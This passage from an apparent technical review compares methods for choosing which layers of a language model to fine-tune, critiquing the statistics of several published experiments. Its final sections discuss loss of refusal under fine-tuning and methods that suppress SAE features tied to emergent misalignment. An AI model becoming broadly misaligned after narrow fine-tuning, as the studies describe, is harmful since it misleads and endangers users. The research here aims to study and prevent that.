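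Because raising L also leaves fewer weights to train, the most useful comparisons are between blocks of equal size at different depths.

### The language of the answer

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) studied models that answer in the wrong language. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, Qwen-3-32B usually answered in English. The team converted the residual stream at each layer into words and found that the question's language began to overtake English only after layer 55 of 64. They therefore trained only the last layers, on about 2,000 multiple-choice business questions with written reasoning. For Qwen, the main text lists the last two layers, but the appendix lists the last three, which matches the stated 1.5 billion trainable weights. For Bloom-7.1B, they trained only the last layer.

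The table shows results for English instructions with questions in other languages. The MMLU questions come from subjects outside business, and MGSM consists of arithmetic word problems.

| Model and test | Measure | Before training | All layers trained | Last layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B, MMLU | Right language | 8.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| | Accuracy | 60.5% | 78.8% | 74.4% |
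| Qwen-3-32B, MGSM | Right language | 6.8% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| | Accuracy | 57.0% | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Bloom-7.1B, MMLU | Right language | 29.5% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| | Accuracy | 22.3% | 33.7% | 21.1% |

The language results fit the hypothesis. A model that can answer a Spanish question already represents the question's language, so training only had to change how the model used that information. Bloom's accuracy also fits. Training all the layers raised accuracy by 11 points, while training just the last layer corrected the language and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

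Training two or three layers at the very end probably did not teach Qwen to calculate, so its improvement in arithmetic may be only an apparent counterexample. Its accuracy on problems entirely in English also rose, from 66.0% to 95.6%, and 66% is low for a model of this size on primary-school arithmetic. Tamo and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have cut off the model's longer solutions before it was fine-tuned. If so, the model mainly learned to finish its answers in the expected form.

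The team also trained a random selection of layers for comparison. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU then fell to 1.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so this training evidently broke the model. Either that set of layers was a bad choice or the training settings did not suit it, and the result is therefore not a good test of whether the position of the trained layers matters.

They also report that middle-layer activations remained as similar across languages as they were before training, and take this as evidence that training did not disturb the model's reasoning. But this check could not have failed on fixed texts, because those layers were frozen.

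Training the last layers had side effects. Tamo and colleagues tried every combination of one to five layers and one to five passes over the data. Training the last four layers of Qwen for five passes cut accuracy from 65.4% to 2.1%, though most other combinations worked. Training the last three layers of Bloom for one pass cut the share of English questions answered in English from 99% to 40%. The training questions were in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so the model had apparently learned partly to avoid English, not just to match the language of the question.

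### Arithmetic

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, divided the OLMo2 models into five equal blocks of layers and put LoRA adapters on different blocks. These are some of the resulting scores on GSM8K, with blocks counted from the input:

| Model | All layers | Best blocks | Worst reported block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.19 | Not given | 0.135 (fifth) |
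| 7 billion | 0.28 | 0.375 (second) | Not given |
| 13 billion | 0.27 | 0.30 (second to fourth) | 0.22 (first) |
| 32 billion | 0.29 | 0.32 (second and third) | 0.25 (first) |

In the smallest model, training only the top fifth of the layers was clearly worse than training all of them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training just one block of layers worked much better than training all of them. Zhao and colleagues call that block "upper-middle", but in their notation it is the second from the input, between 20% and 40% of the way up. Freezing the lower 40% of this model would therefore have excluded the most useful block from training.

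The comparison with full-layer training has two weaknesses. The team say they kept the number of trainable weights nearly constant, but they list only ranks 8 and 64, and one fifth of the layers would need about rank 40 to match rank 8 on all of them. They also picked the best combination for each model after seeing the scores, which exaggerates its advantage, and the best combination was different for each model.

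Comparing single blocks avoids the first problem. In the 13-billion-parameter model, each tenth of the layers was trained separately and tested on ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the lowest block to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the highest. Position clearly affected the scores, but it is less clear what they measure, because if the test was the usual yes-or-no judgement of whether a statement is hateful, every model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

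The hypothesis could explain why training only the top fifth of the smallest model gave poor results on GSM8K. The model probably needs several layers to work out the next step of a solution, and the lower layers may have mostly determined that step before the top fifth begins. If so, training the top fifth could change how the model writes the step down but would do little to help it find a better one. The hypothesis does not explain why training only the lowest fifth gave poor results in the two larger models, since all the later layers could have used whatever that training added.

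The scores for a single fifth of the layers also measure only the effect of training that block alone. They don't show how well it would work to freeze the lower 40% of a model and train the other three fifths together.

The layers that change most during ordinary fine-tuning are not necessarily the most useful ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the whole 13-billion-parameter model, the weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers. Chopra found that SAE features also changed more towards the output. But the top tenth of the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest ToxiGen score when trained alone. Freezing the lower layers because their features hardly drift may therefore exclude the layers where training would help most.

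### Classifying, translating and remembering a text

For some tasks, the layers near the output are the best to train. *FedQuad* (2025) compares training different groups of four layers in RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model that reads text but does not generate it. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, training consecutive layers from the output end preserved accuracy well, while training the lowest layers added little. The groups were the same size, so the difference comes from their position. But training only the top layers of the smallest OLMo2 model worked poorly for arithmetic.

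The difference may come from what each task requires as output. For MNLI, the model only has to choose one of three labels, so if the middle layers already represent how the sentences relate, the top layers need only learn which label goes with which relation. Solving a word problem takes many steps, and the model can make a mistake at any of them. However, this explanation is post hoc. Someone who expected MNLI to need new reasoning would have predicted the opposite result, and only a probe of the middle layers before training could have settled the question.

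In *LLaMAX2* (2025), training only the top fifteen layers improved translation over the untuned model, and so did training only the bottom four. Training both sets together gave the best translations. This makes sense if the lower layers help the model read the source language and the upper layers help it write the target language. Freezing the lower layers would then lose part of the improvement.

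The combination also had more trainable weights than either set alone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of layer position. But more weights did not always help. Also training layer 20, which is just below the top fifteen, made the translations worse, and the team left it frozen.

*ETT* (2025) fine-tunes a model on a document too long for it to read at once, so that it can answer questions about the document from its weights. The method trains one matrix in each layer's MLP. Training these matrices in only the top 80% of layers worked about as well as training them all, and training the top 60% lost little. Performance on LongBench, a set of tests on long documents, fell sharply when the researchers froze more than the lowest 40%.

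So upper layers can store new content, as long as there are enough of them. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because the model learns the document during training and does not have to compute it from the question. The hypothesis might also explain the sharp fall, since a stored fact is useful only if its layer comes late enough for the question to be recognisable in its input and early enough for other layers to use the result. But freezing more layers also left fewer matrices to hold the document, so the experiment does not show whether the fall came from a shortage of space or a bad position.

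### Joining two facts

Suppose a model has learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. To answer the question "Where was Russ's spouse born?", it has to find Hay first and then Hay's birthplace. Researchers call this a two-hop question. If the model must answer without writing out the steps, it needs to complete the first hop in lower layers than the second.

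Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, but two-hop questions about only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, but failed when it had seen the second fact only on its own.

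To find the cause, the team looked inside the model. By layer 5, the residual stream represented the linking person or thing (Hay, in the example), even for questions the model got wrong. For single-fact questions, the lower layers had already found the answer by that layer. The layers above did little more than convert it into a word, so they had never had to look up those facts.

The researchers then trained only layer 5 and above on the facts that had caused trouble. The input was activation vectors for the entity and the relation instead of words, and the training included no two-hop questions. The model then did substantially better on the questions it had failed.

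This is the best support for the hypothesis, because the team had already shown that the information was available and that the upper layers were not using it. The upper layers also learned facts, since they in effect gained their own copy of the information in the lower layers. But the model was tiny and the inputs were unusual. Training on ordinary examples, which enter at the first layer, might not have the same effect on the upper layers.

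An experiment on a larger model turned out differently. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tried to store invented facts in the right order in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions about 450 sets of facts, and went through the three stages twice. On 243 other sets, the model's immediate answers stayed close to chance.

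This should at least have been possible under the hypothesis, because the lower layers could find Hay and the layers that held Hay's birthplace came after them. The failure shows that having information at the right depth is not enough.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason. Layers 12 to 24 learned the second fact from text containing the name "Hay", so they may have learned to respond to the activations that the written name produces, which could differ from those that "Russ's spouse" produces. There are other possible reasons. The staged training also made the model worse at single facts and at two-hop questions answered step by step, and the final stage could have changed where the model stored the facts.

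The same problem could affect a layer chosen by its SAE features. A feature for Hay might be active at L on both the training examples and the kind of prompt researchers care about, while other parts of the stream differ enough that the training does not carry over to those prompts. Researchers could check this by comparing activations at L on the two sets.

### Describing its own choices

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested whether models can describe preferences they have learned only through examples. They made up 100 characters, each with five hidden weights. One might give the importance of noise when Gregor Samsa chooses a washing machine. The training examples contained only the characters' choices between two options, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to report the weights as numbers.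 They inferred a second set of weights from the model's actual choices, and defined

faithfulness = correlation between the reported weights and the inferred ones.

A faithfulness of 1 means the reports match the choices, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the reports tend to be the opposite of the choices.

When the team trained rank-8 adapters in all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model learned to choose well but could not report its preferences faithfully. The team then trained only the first 5 to 35 layers, in steps of 5, and froze the rest. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports markedly more faithful, and the inferred weights still correlated at 0.75 or higher with the intended ones.

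They also did the reverse, freezing the lower layers and training those above, as in the procedure this report describes. Faithfulness was about zero when they froze the first 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers, and negative when they froze the first 5, 10 or 15.

The model's reports were fairly faithful when the adapters were on the first 20 layers, but unrelated to its choices when they were on the last 20. Both sets of adapters have the same number of trainable weights, so that number cannot explain the difference.

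Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model already has some process for putting preferences into words, and that this process can use only preferences that appear in early enough layers. Their tests on the 64-layer Qwen3-32B support this. They trained small adapters for new characters on top of a faithful and an unfaithful version of the model. In both, the reports depended most on the adapter at layer 38. The choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones, which is probably too late for the reporting process to use.

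The hypothesis explains this only with an added assumption. When the upper layers learn a preference, they produce new information that the model can use to choose, but behaviours that depend on processes in lower layers may have no access to it. Training above L can therefore change the behaviour in the training examples while leaving a closely related one unchanged. This is useful for a researcher who wants a narrow change, but a problem for one who wants the model's answers about itself to reflect its new behaviour.

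The negative values remain unexplained. If the reporting process merely missed the new preferences, reports should be unrelated to choices rather than opposed to them. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that faithful early representations and unfaithful late ones compete during training, but this does not explain why the late ones would reverse the reports.

A model can give faithful reports even when its upper layers are trained. When every layer of Qwen3-32B was trained, its faithfulness rose from 0.25 after 1,000 steps to 0.83 after 3,000, although its choices were already good after 1,000. In a large enough model, longer training apparently moved the preferences to lower layers even though no layers were frozen.

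### Behaviours that freezing does not protect

If training the upper layers can change how a model uses information, it can also stop the model from using information it used before. Refusal can be lost this way. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that freezing the lower layers where they had located refusal did not reliably preserve it, though it could help when the training data accidentally contained a few harmful examples.

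General ability gained only a little protection in Zhao and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, on two sets of instructions and conversations:

| Trained blocks | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| All | 14.70 | 13.76 |
| First fifth | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| Third and fourth fifths | 14.54 | 13.60 |
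| Top fifth | 14.65 | 13.72 |

Training with the lower 80% of the model frozen produced about 70% to 80% of the increase seen when training every layer. Training only two middle blocks produced almost no increase. All these increases are close to 1% or smaller, so none of the models lost much, but the results give no reason to expect fewer side effects from training only the upper layers.

Research on image models suggests that comparisons of side effects are fairer when they account for how well each model learned its new task. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports seven series of experiments in which researchers froze different amounts of an object detector, a network that finds and names things in pictures. In three of the seven, the version with the most layers trained did not lose the most earlier ability. On one dataset, the depth of training alone explained only 5% of the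 variation in this loss. Adding how well the detector had learned its new task raised this to 80%, and once that was accounted for, training more layers went with greater loss, as expected.

A model with most of its layers frozen may keep its old abilities partly because it has learned less of the new task. To find out whether freezing itself protects those abilities, researchers would have to train the restricted model and one with all layers trainable to the same level on the new task, then compare what each has lost.

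## Whether layers chosen by features do better than other layers

The most direct test of choosing layers by their SAE features is the number theory experiment by Lei and colleagues. Fine-tuning 14 layers with strong number theory features improved the model much more than fine-tuning all 34. But a block of middle layers picked by hand did almost as well, and the team reports no results for random sets of layers, so the features may have had little to do with the improvement.

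The team trained every layer before choosing where to keep the update and never trained adapters in the 14 layers alone, so the experiment does not test restricted training.

### The number theory experiment

Lei and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B-IT on Minerva Math, a set of 5,000 competition problems in seven subjects. These are the results on the 540 number theory problems:

| Version of the model | Layers changed | Correct answers | Accuracy |
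|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 160 | 29.6% |
| Update added everywhere | 34 | 162 | 30.0% |
| Update projected onto feature directions | 14 | 183 | 33.9% |
| Update added in the selected layers | 14 | 213 | 39.4% |

Adding the update to every layer roughly reproduces the ordinary fine-tuned model. That model had trained on 3,865 number theory problems, five times each, and answered only two more test problems correctly than the original. So the selected layers did better than a fine-tuning run that had barely improved the model. Fine-tuning with fewer passes or a lower learning rate might have matched them without any selection. The team say they searched for the best scale for each baseline, but they don't say which scales they tried for the 34-layer version.

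Accuracy also rose well beyond number theory, by 8.1 points in counting and probability, 6.7 in geometry, 6.7 in prealgebra and 5.7 in algebra. This is surprising if the edit worked by strengthening number theory in particular, since the score picks layers with a feature that responds to number theory and not to other mathematics. The edited model may instead have more often stated its final answers in a form the grader could read, as happened early in Du and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment. Counting unreadable answers before and after the edit would test this.

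When the team chose layers for counting and probability instead, they found only marginal effects. They suggest that the relevant features, about 180 across 18 layers, were too spread out. That may be right, but the method has still worked clearly for only one subject in one model.

All seven tests are mathematical, so they can't show whether the edit harmed anything else.

### Checking the statistics

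To compare the edited model with the original, Lei and colleagues divided the difference in accuracy by its standard error:

z = (0.394 − 0.296) / √(0.394 × 0.606 / 540 + 0.296 × 0.704 / 540) = 0.098 / 0.0288 ≈ 3.41.

If the two models were equally good, a difference this large in either direction would occur with probability 0.0007. This calculation is correct but treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models answered the same problems. A paired test, which uses only the problems that exactly one model got right, would usually be more sensitive.

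The bigger concern is that 39.4% was the best of more than 30 configurations. Multiplying p by the number of configurations, a simple and rather strict correction, gives 0.0007 × 30 ≈ 0.02, so the improvement over the original model probably isn't just luck from trying many configurations. The team count five of the seven subjects as significantly improved, but only number theory, algebra and prealgebra remain significant after correcting for seven tests.

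They also seem to have tuned the scale on the test problems. They chose the threshold for selecting layers on separate validation data, but they mention no validation data for the scale, and they report the accuracy of different scales on the same 540 problems. This probably did not inflate the result much. With the same 14 layers, every scale they report from 0.70 to 1.10 gave an accuracy between 37.8% and 39.4%. At the natural choice of 1.00, accuracy was 37.8% and z was 2.84.

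These calculations don't account for variation between training runs. The team repeated the evaluation and got identical accuracies, but this shows only that the evaluation has no randomness. A second fine-tuning run on the same data would have produced a different update. The closest thing to a replication used 6,155 problems, still focused on number theory, and gave 37.8% with the same layers. A third update, from 20,000 problems in mixed subjects, gave about 31%. The team have not released their code, though they give the layer scores and most of the settings.

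### Other sets of layers

The comparison with all 34 layers shows that leaving some layers out helped. Showing that the features identified the right layers would require the selected set to do better than other sets of similar size. Lei and colleagues report z for several sets, and the accuracies below follow from those values.

| Layers changed | Number | Best scale | z | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
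| Seven highest scores | 7 | Not given | 2.02 | 35.4% |
| Score of at least 4.5 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 31.7% |
| Score of at least 4 | 14 | 0.80 | 3.41 | 39.4% |
| Score of at least 3.5 | 17 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 36.3% |
| Score of at least 4, without layers 30–32 | 11 | 1.00 | 3.22 | 38.9% |
| Middle block, layers 17–27 | 11 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 37.0% |

The middle block, which can be chosen without an SAE, led to 200 correct answers, 13 fewer than the selected layers. This gap of 2.4 points has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so it is well within sampling error on an unpaired test. A paired test would find it significant only if the two models differed in correctness on at most 43 of the 540 problems, which seems unlikely for two different edits. Lei and colleagues call such mid-layer choices insufficient, but their data don't establish this.

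The middle block overlaps heavily with the selected set, which includes nine of its 11 layers. The selected set is layers 14 to 32 without 16, 18, 26, 28 and 29. The obvious control would be to fine-tune all 19 layers in that range. If that worked equally well, the useful finding would be to leave out the lower part of the model, which requires much less information than a score for every layer.

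The threshold results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the score measures a layer's importance. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.5 removes layers 14, 15 and 24, which have the three lowest scores in the selected set (4.07 to 4.21), and accuracy falls by 7.8 points. The team conclude that these layers carry essential number theory computation. Removing layers 30 to 32 instead, which include the highest-scoring layer in the model, lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points.

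Layers 14, 15 and 24 cannot really be essential either, because the seven-layer set contains none of them and did slightly better than the 11-layer set, which has the same seven layers plus four more. As layers are added in order of rank, accuracy goes from 35.4% to 31.7%, 39.4% and 36.3%, then to 30.0% with every layer. Some of these changes are probably noise, but noise is an unlikely explanation for the rise from 31.7% to 39.4% (z ≈ 2.7).

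Interactions between layers are a more likely cause. The update came from training all the layers together, so the change at layer 20 may work properly only when the changes at layers 14 and 15 have altered its input. This dependence makes the result for any one set of layers hard to predict, and a score that rates each layer separately cannot measure it.

The scores have no natural gap at 4, the threshold the team describe as separating specialised layers from unspecialised ones. Two layers just below it score 3.74 and 3.83, and the next two above score 4.07 and 4.09.

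There is no good evidence for their further claim that the number of layers multiplied by the best scale is roughly constant, at about 11.2, as though the model had a fixed budget for modification. The product is 11.2 for 14 layers (14 × 0.80) and 11 for 11 layers (11 × 1.00), but it is 17 for 17 layers (17 × 1.00), where the rule would have predicted a scale of 0.66. The best scale is also poorly determined. With 14 layers, scales of 0.70 and 1.10 both gave 38.7%, although their products are 9.8 and 15.4.

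### Why projecting the update loses so much

Lei and colleagues originally hoped to use SAEs more precisely, by adding only the part of a selected layer's update that lay along the decoder directions of its number theory features. This projected update was about 2.1% of the full update's size with the 16,000-feature SAEs and about 3.5% with the 262,000-feature SAEs. It did not significantly improve performance in any subject.

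They attribute the loss to a mismatch between decoder directions, which describe the activations that pass through a model, and task vectors, which describe changes to the weights that process those activations. An update can be useful without writing anything along a number theory feature's direction. For example, it might change which earlier tokens attention reads, or what an MLP computes after it detects a remainder problem. Restricting the update to the feature's direction discards all of these changes.

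There is also a simpler reason. The residual stream in this model has 2,560 dimensions, and the paper labels these versions "rank-3", which probably means three feature directions per layer. If an update is spread evenly over d dimensions, keeping k of them preserves a fraction √(k/d) of its size:

√(3/2560) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4%.

So three random directions would have kept about as much of the update as the three feature directions did. The update apparently aligned no better with the number theory features than with random directions, and keeping so few dimensions predictably discarded nearly all of it.

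The poor result could therefore come from the size of the projected update or from its direction. To separate the two, one could scale the projected update back up to its size before projection and compare it with an equally large projection onto three random directions. The scale factor would have to be about 30 to 50, whereas the best projected version used 0.70. Without this comparison, the experiment shows only that a tiny edit did little, as almost any edit that small would.

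The contrast in the results is also weaker than the paper suggests. The gap between 33.9% and 39.4% has a z of 1.90, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The seven-layer version with the unprojected update answered only eight more problems correctly than the best projected version. The paper also states that every unprojected edit with at least seven selected layers was significant, but its own 11-layer set has a z of 0.73.

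### Choosing layers without an SAE

Several other methods rank layers using quantities available from any open model. The studies below train adapters only in the chosen layers, so they are closer to restricted fine-tuning than the Gemma experiment is.

One such quantity is the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the training loss would change if a layer's weights changed. Saket (2026), in *Aletheia*, added up each layer's gradient size over five batches of training data and put adapters on the half of the layers with the largest totals. Over ten models with three runs each, training took 23.1% less time on average, and scores on general tests stayed roughly the same.

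This result is about speed, and adapting any half of the layers would save much of the same time because it removes half the adapters. Saket did not compare the chosen layers with a random half. The tests of general knowledge used only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and small declines would be hard to detect. Even when the restricted models used the time saved to train for 25% more steps, their loss on held-out data was 10% to 18% higher than with adapters in every layer.

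Other researchers look at how much each layer changes the residual stream. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, computed

similarity = (h_before · h_after) / (‖h_before‖ ‖h_after‖)

at the last token of each input, averaged it over inputs from the target task, and put adapters on the layers with the lowest values. Layers with low similarity also tended to have large squared gradients, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91, and the similarity takes much less computation. The measure partly reflects depth, however, because an addition of the same size turns the longer vectors of later layers less.

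When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on mathematics, choosing layers by their features protected its other abilities unusually well. Its average accuracy on three commonsense tests was 59.1% before training, 43.8% after training with adapters in every layer, and 58.1% after training with adapters in only the chosen layers. The restricted model was also slightly more accurate in mathematics (66.9% compared with 65.8%), so it did not keep its other abilities merely by learning less.

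In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) used a different similarity measure, which compares how a whole set of examples is arranged in a layer's inputs and in its outputs. They adapted half the layers of three 7-billion-parameter models and tested the models on mathematics and coding. LLaMA 2 and Mistral mostly improved on published results for adapters in every layer, while Gemma did slightly worse.

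They also compared their choice with training the middle half of the layers. With standard LoRA, this simple depth rule again did about as well. Across three models and four tests, the similarity measure scored higher in six of the 12 comparisons and the middle layers in the other six. The similarity measure's average was about half a point higher, but entirely because of one coding result for Mistral, 48.2% against 40.6%.

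A more direct way to rank layers is to disable parts of each one. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, set the output of a layer's attention part to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's preferred next token. They did the same for the MLP, added the two changes, and averaged over about 30 inputs:

score = average of |p − p without attention| + |p − p without MLP|.

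In each of eight models, adapting only the highest-scoring half of the layers gave accuracy 0.2 to 1.9 points higher than adapting all of them. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, the chance of all eight favouring the restricted version would be 1 in 256. The gains are small, though, and the table gives only one result per model. In separate experiments that adapted smaller shares of the layers, with three runs each, the average gains were 0.17 to 1.57 points.

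Some results also look fragile. Adapting 11 of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B, rather than all of them, raised average accuracy on eight commonsense tests by 1.9 points. Of this, 1.65 points came from one test, PIQA, on which the full-layer version scored only 60.6%. Full-layer adaptation scored 76.0% on PIQA at a lower adapter rank and 74.2% at a higher one, so the 60.6% run probably went wrong.

The apparent benefit of restricting the layers depends on what researchers measure, because perplexity was worse when layers were left out. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 36-layer model on Chinese instructions, perplexity was 5.75 with adapters in every layer and 9.04 with adapters in only the best 20.

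Their method can also be used when the lower layers are frozen. In two runs with a 24-layer Qwen model, they chose eight layers from the upper half only. Compared with choosing from the whole model, this raised perplexity by 0.6% on code and 1.8% on English instructions. Taking the top eight layers without ranking them raised it by 2.2% and 4.4%. So a researcher who freezes everything below a selected layer L might still gain a little by choosing among the layers above it.

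### Comparisons with random layers

Three of these studies of layer choice have a random control: Pang and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues, and Henry (2026). Henry's *Beyond Static Snapshots* tests a method that adapts the layers most active on the target task. Henry trained Qwen 2.5 3B on its own correct solutions to scheduling problems, with adapters in eight of the model's 36 layers.

| Method of choosing | Model and test | Chosen layers | Random layers |
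|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Qwen 2.5 3B, scheduling | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Input–output similarity | Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| Input–output similarity | Llama-3.2-1B, commonsense | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Disabling parts of layers | Qwen 3B, instructions | 75.2% | 70.2% |

In Henry's experiment, random layers did as well as those chosen by features, with standard deviations of about three points. The model had solved 13.3% of the problems before training. A researcher who compared only the trained and untrained models would have seen a large improvement and might have credited it to the choice of layers.

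The commonsense result is weaker than it looks because both scores, 31.8% and 27.1%, are close to chance. Two of the three tests have four options and the third has three, so guessing would average about 28%. Commonsense ability is much more clearly protected in the 3-billion-parameter model, but there is no matching comparison with randomly chosen layers for that model.

The five-point gain from disabling parts of layers is the best evidence that choosing layers carefully can help, but even there the exact choice was not critical. When Zuo and colleagues ranked the layers using programming instructions and then trained on English ones, accuracy was 73.5%, so about two thirds of the gain remained. The perplexity results were similarly mixed. With 12 of 36 layers, the ranked choice reached a perplexity of 12.32, compared with 16.42 for random layers and 14.06 for the first 12. With 28 layers,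 taking the first 28 was better than using the ranking.

The methods also pick very different layers. In a small Qwen model, Zuo and colleagues found that the three lowest layers were among the seven most important for all four datasets they examined. Squared gradients in Pang and colleagues' Llama models were also generally highest in the early layers. By contrast, the SAE score for number theory selected no layers below layer 14. These are different models and tasks, and a layer that matters for almost any text will not look specific to number theory. But if such different selections can all match or beat training every layer, there may be many good sets of layers, and finding one may not require knowing much about what the layers represent.

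### A comparison that would decide the matter

To test whether layers chosen by SAE features do better, researchers would have to compare them with other sets of layers on the same model and data. Every set should have the same number of layers and the same number of trainable weights, and researchers should tune the learning rate or scale separately for each set on validation problems. Otherwise, one set might do better because the default settings suit it.

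Randomly chosen sets of layers are the most important comparison to add. Some should come from the whole model and others from the same range of depths as the feature-based set, because a method that only avoids the lower layers would beat sets drawn from the whole model. The number of layers in each set also matters. Any two sets of 14 chosen from the 19 layers between 14 and 32 share at least nine layers, so they would be hard to tell apart. Sets of seven would share only two or three on average.

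A researcher could test 99 random sets of layers and see where the feature-based set ranks among them. If choosing by features were no better than chance, the feature-based set would rank first only about once in 100 attempts. This test is practical for a task vector because the update already exists, and each new set requires only another test. Lei and colleagues used about 290 GPU-hours to test more than 30 configurations on all 5,000 problems. Testing 99 sets on only the 540 number theory problems would take roughly 100 GPU-hours.

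The comparison should also include layers chosen by gradient size, by similarity, or by disabling parts of layers, as well as a plain block of middle layers. If layers chosen by SAE features beat random layers but not these alternatives, there would be little reason to train or download an SAE for every layer just to choose which layers to fine-tune.

Several training runs would show how much the ranking depends on one particular update. The tests should cover the target skill, related skills and unrelated skills, and compare side effects between models that have learned the target skill equally well. Releasing the result for each problem would allow paired statistical tests. These would help a great deal, because an unpaired test would need about 6,400 problems per model to detect a real difference between 37.0% and 39.4% four times out of five.

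Researchers should also run the comparison in two ways, once by training all layers and keeping only the changes to the selected ones, and once by training only the selected layers, because a set of layers could do well in one test and badly in the other.

Random sampling is unnecessary when training the layers above a single selected layer L. A 34-layer model has only 33 possible values of L, so a researcher with a small model could try them all.

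## Training that constrains the features themselves

Besides using SAE features to choose layers, researchers can remove a feature while the model trains, add a penalty for strengthening it, or start an adapter from its decoder direction. Each approach has worked in at least one published experiment, but the unwanted behaviour came back when researchers trained with the penalty for longer. The penalty also has no effect if the layers up to the feature's own layer are frozen, so it conflicts with training only the upper layers.

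### Removing a concept during training

Training data often fit more than one rule. Suppose a researcher trains a model to guess people's jobs from short biographies, and all the nurses in the data are women. The model can reduce its loss by learning what nurses do or by learning that nurses are women, and nothing in the data favours the first rule.

Concept ablation fine-tuning makes the unwanted rule harder to learn. The researcher finds SAE features for gender and removes their directions from the residual stream throughout training. For a decoder direction w of length 1, the simplest way is to replace the residual stream x with

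x′ = x − (x · w) w,

which subtracts the part of x that lies along w. If x is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the later layers receive (0, 4).

In the forward pass, the subtraction leaves the layers above with nothing along w, so they cannot use that direction to reduce the loss. In the backward pass, the gradient goes through the same subtraction and loses its component along w, so training does not push the layers below to write more in that direction. Other directions may still carry information about gender, and training can use those.

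*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes this method, which removes directions only during training, from steering, which removes them while the model is in use. The finished model therefore needs no SAE. But its upper layers then receive directions that were missing throughout their training, and only tests can show whether they ignore them.

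Casademunt, Juang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*. The first was a gender-bias task whose training data contained a misleading correlation. Removing the chosen features eliminated the model's reliance on the correlation, and the model did well on data without it. The second was a double multiple-choice task, in which the model had to learn to answer the intended question and ignore another. The method succeeded in 12 of 16 versions of this task. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation* reports 13 successes in 17 cases, which is consistent with those 12 plus the gender task, and reports that removing random features did significantly worse.

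Casademunt and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the method reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that it requires training an SAE for each new model and interpreting its features by hand, and that nobody has tested it across the range of model sizes they studied.

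*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compares removing features during training with removing them afterwards, in a model that had learned to produce the content its training data warned against. Setting four related features to zero while the model generated text left the rate of this content at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the same features set to zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The additional training alone could have removed the behaviour. Fine-tuning on the same data with the features left active would show how much removing them contributed.

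### Penalising stronger features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, left the features in place and penalised training for strengthening them. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and they used an SAE at the output of layer 20. They chose the features in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad financial advice, which makes it broadly misaligned.
2. Run the original and the misaligned copy on 44 prompts, and keep the 250 features whose average activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most.
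3. Steer with each feature. Pushing the original model in the direction of the change should make it more misaligned, and pushing the misaligned copy the other way should make it less so.
4. Adjust the steering strength for each promising feature so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, then keep the 20 features with the largest effects.

This selection is stricter than most of the methods described earlier, because a feature has to change behaviour in both directions.

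They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it with an extra term in the loss. Write z for a feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ for its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. For features that rise with misalignment the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

and for features that fall with misalignment it is

max(0, z₀ − z)².

The team added these up over the 20 features, averaged over the tokens of the training answers, and used

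total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty.

If a rising feature had an activation of 2 in the original model, it adds 0.25 to the penalty when its activation is now 2.5 and nothing when it is now 1.5. The penalty therefore doesn't prevent training from weakening the feature or from changing features outside the set. After training, the researcher discards the SAE and the frozen copy, and the fine-tuned model runs as usual.

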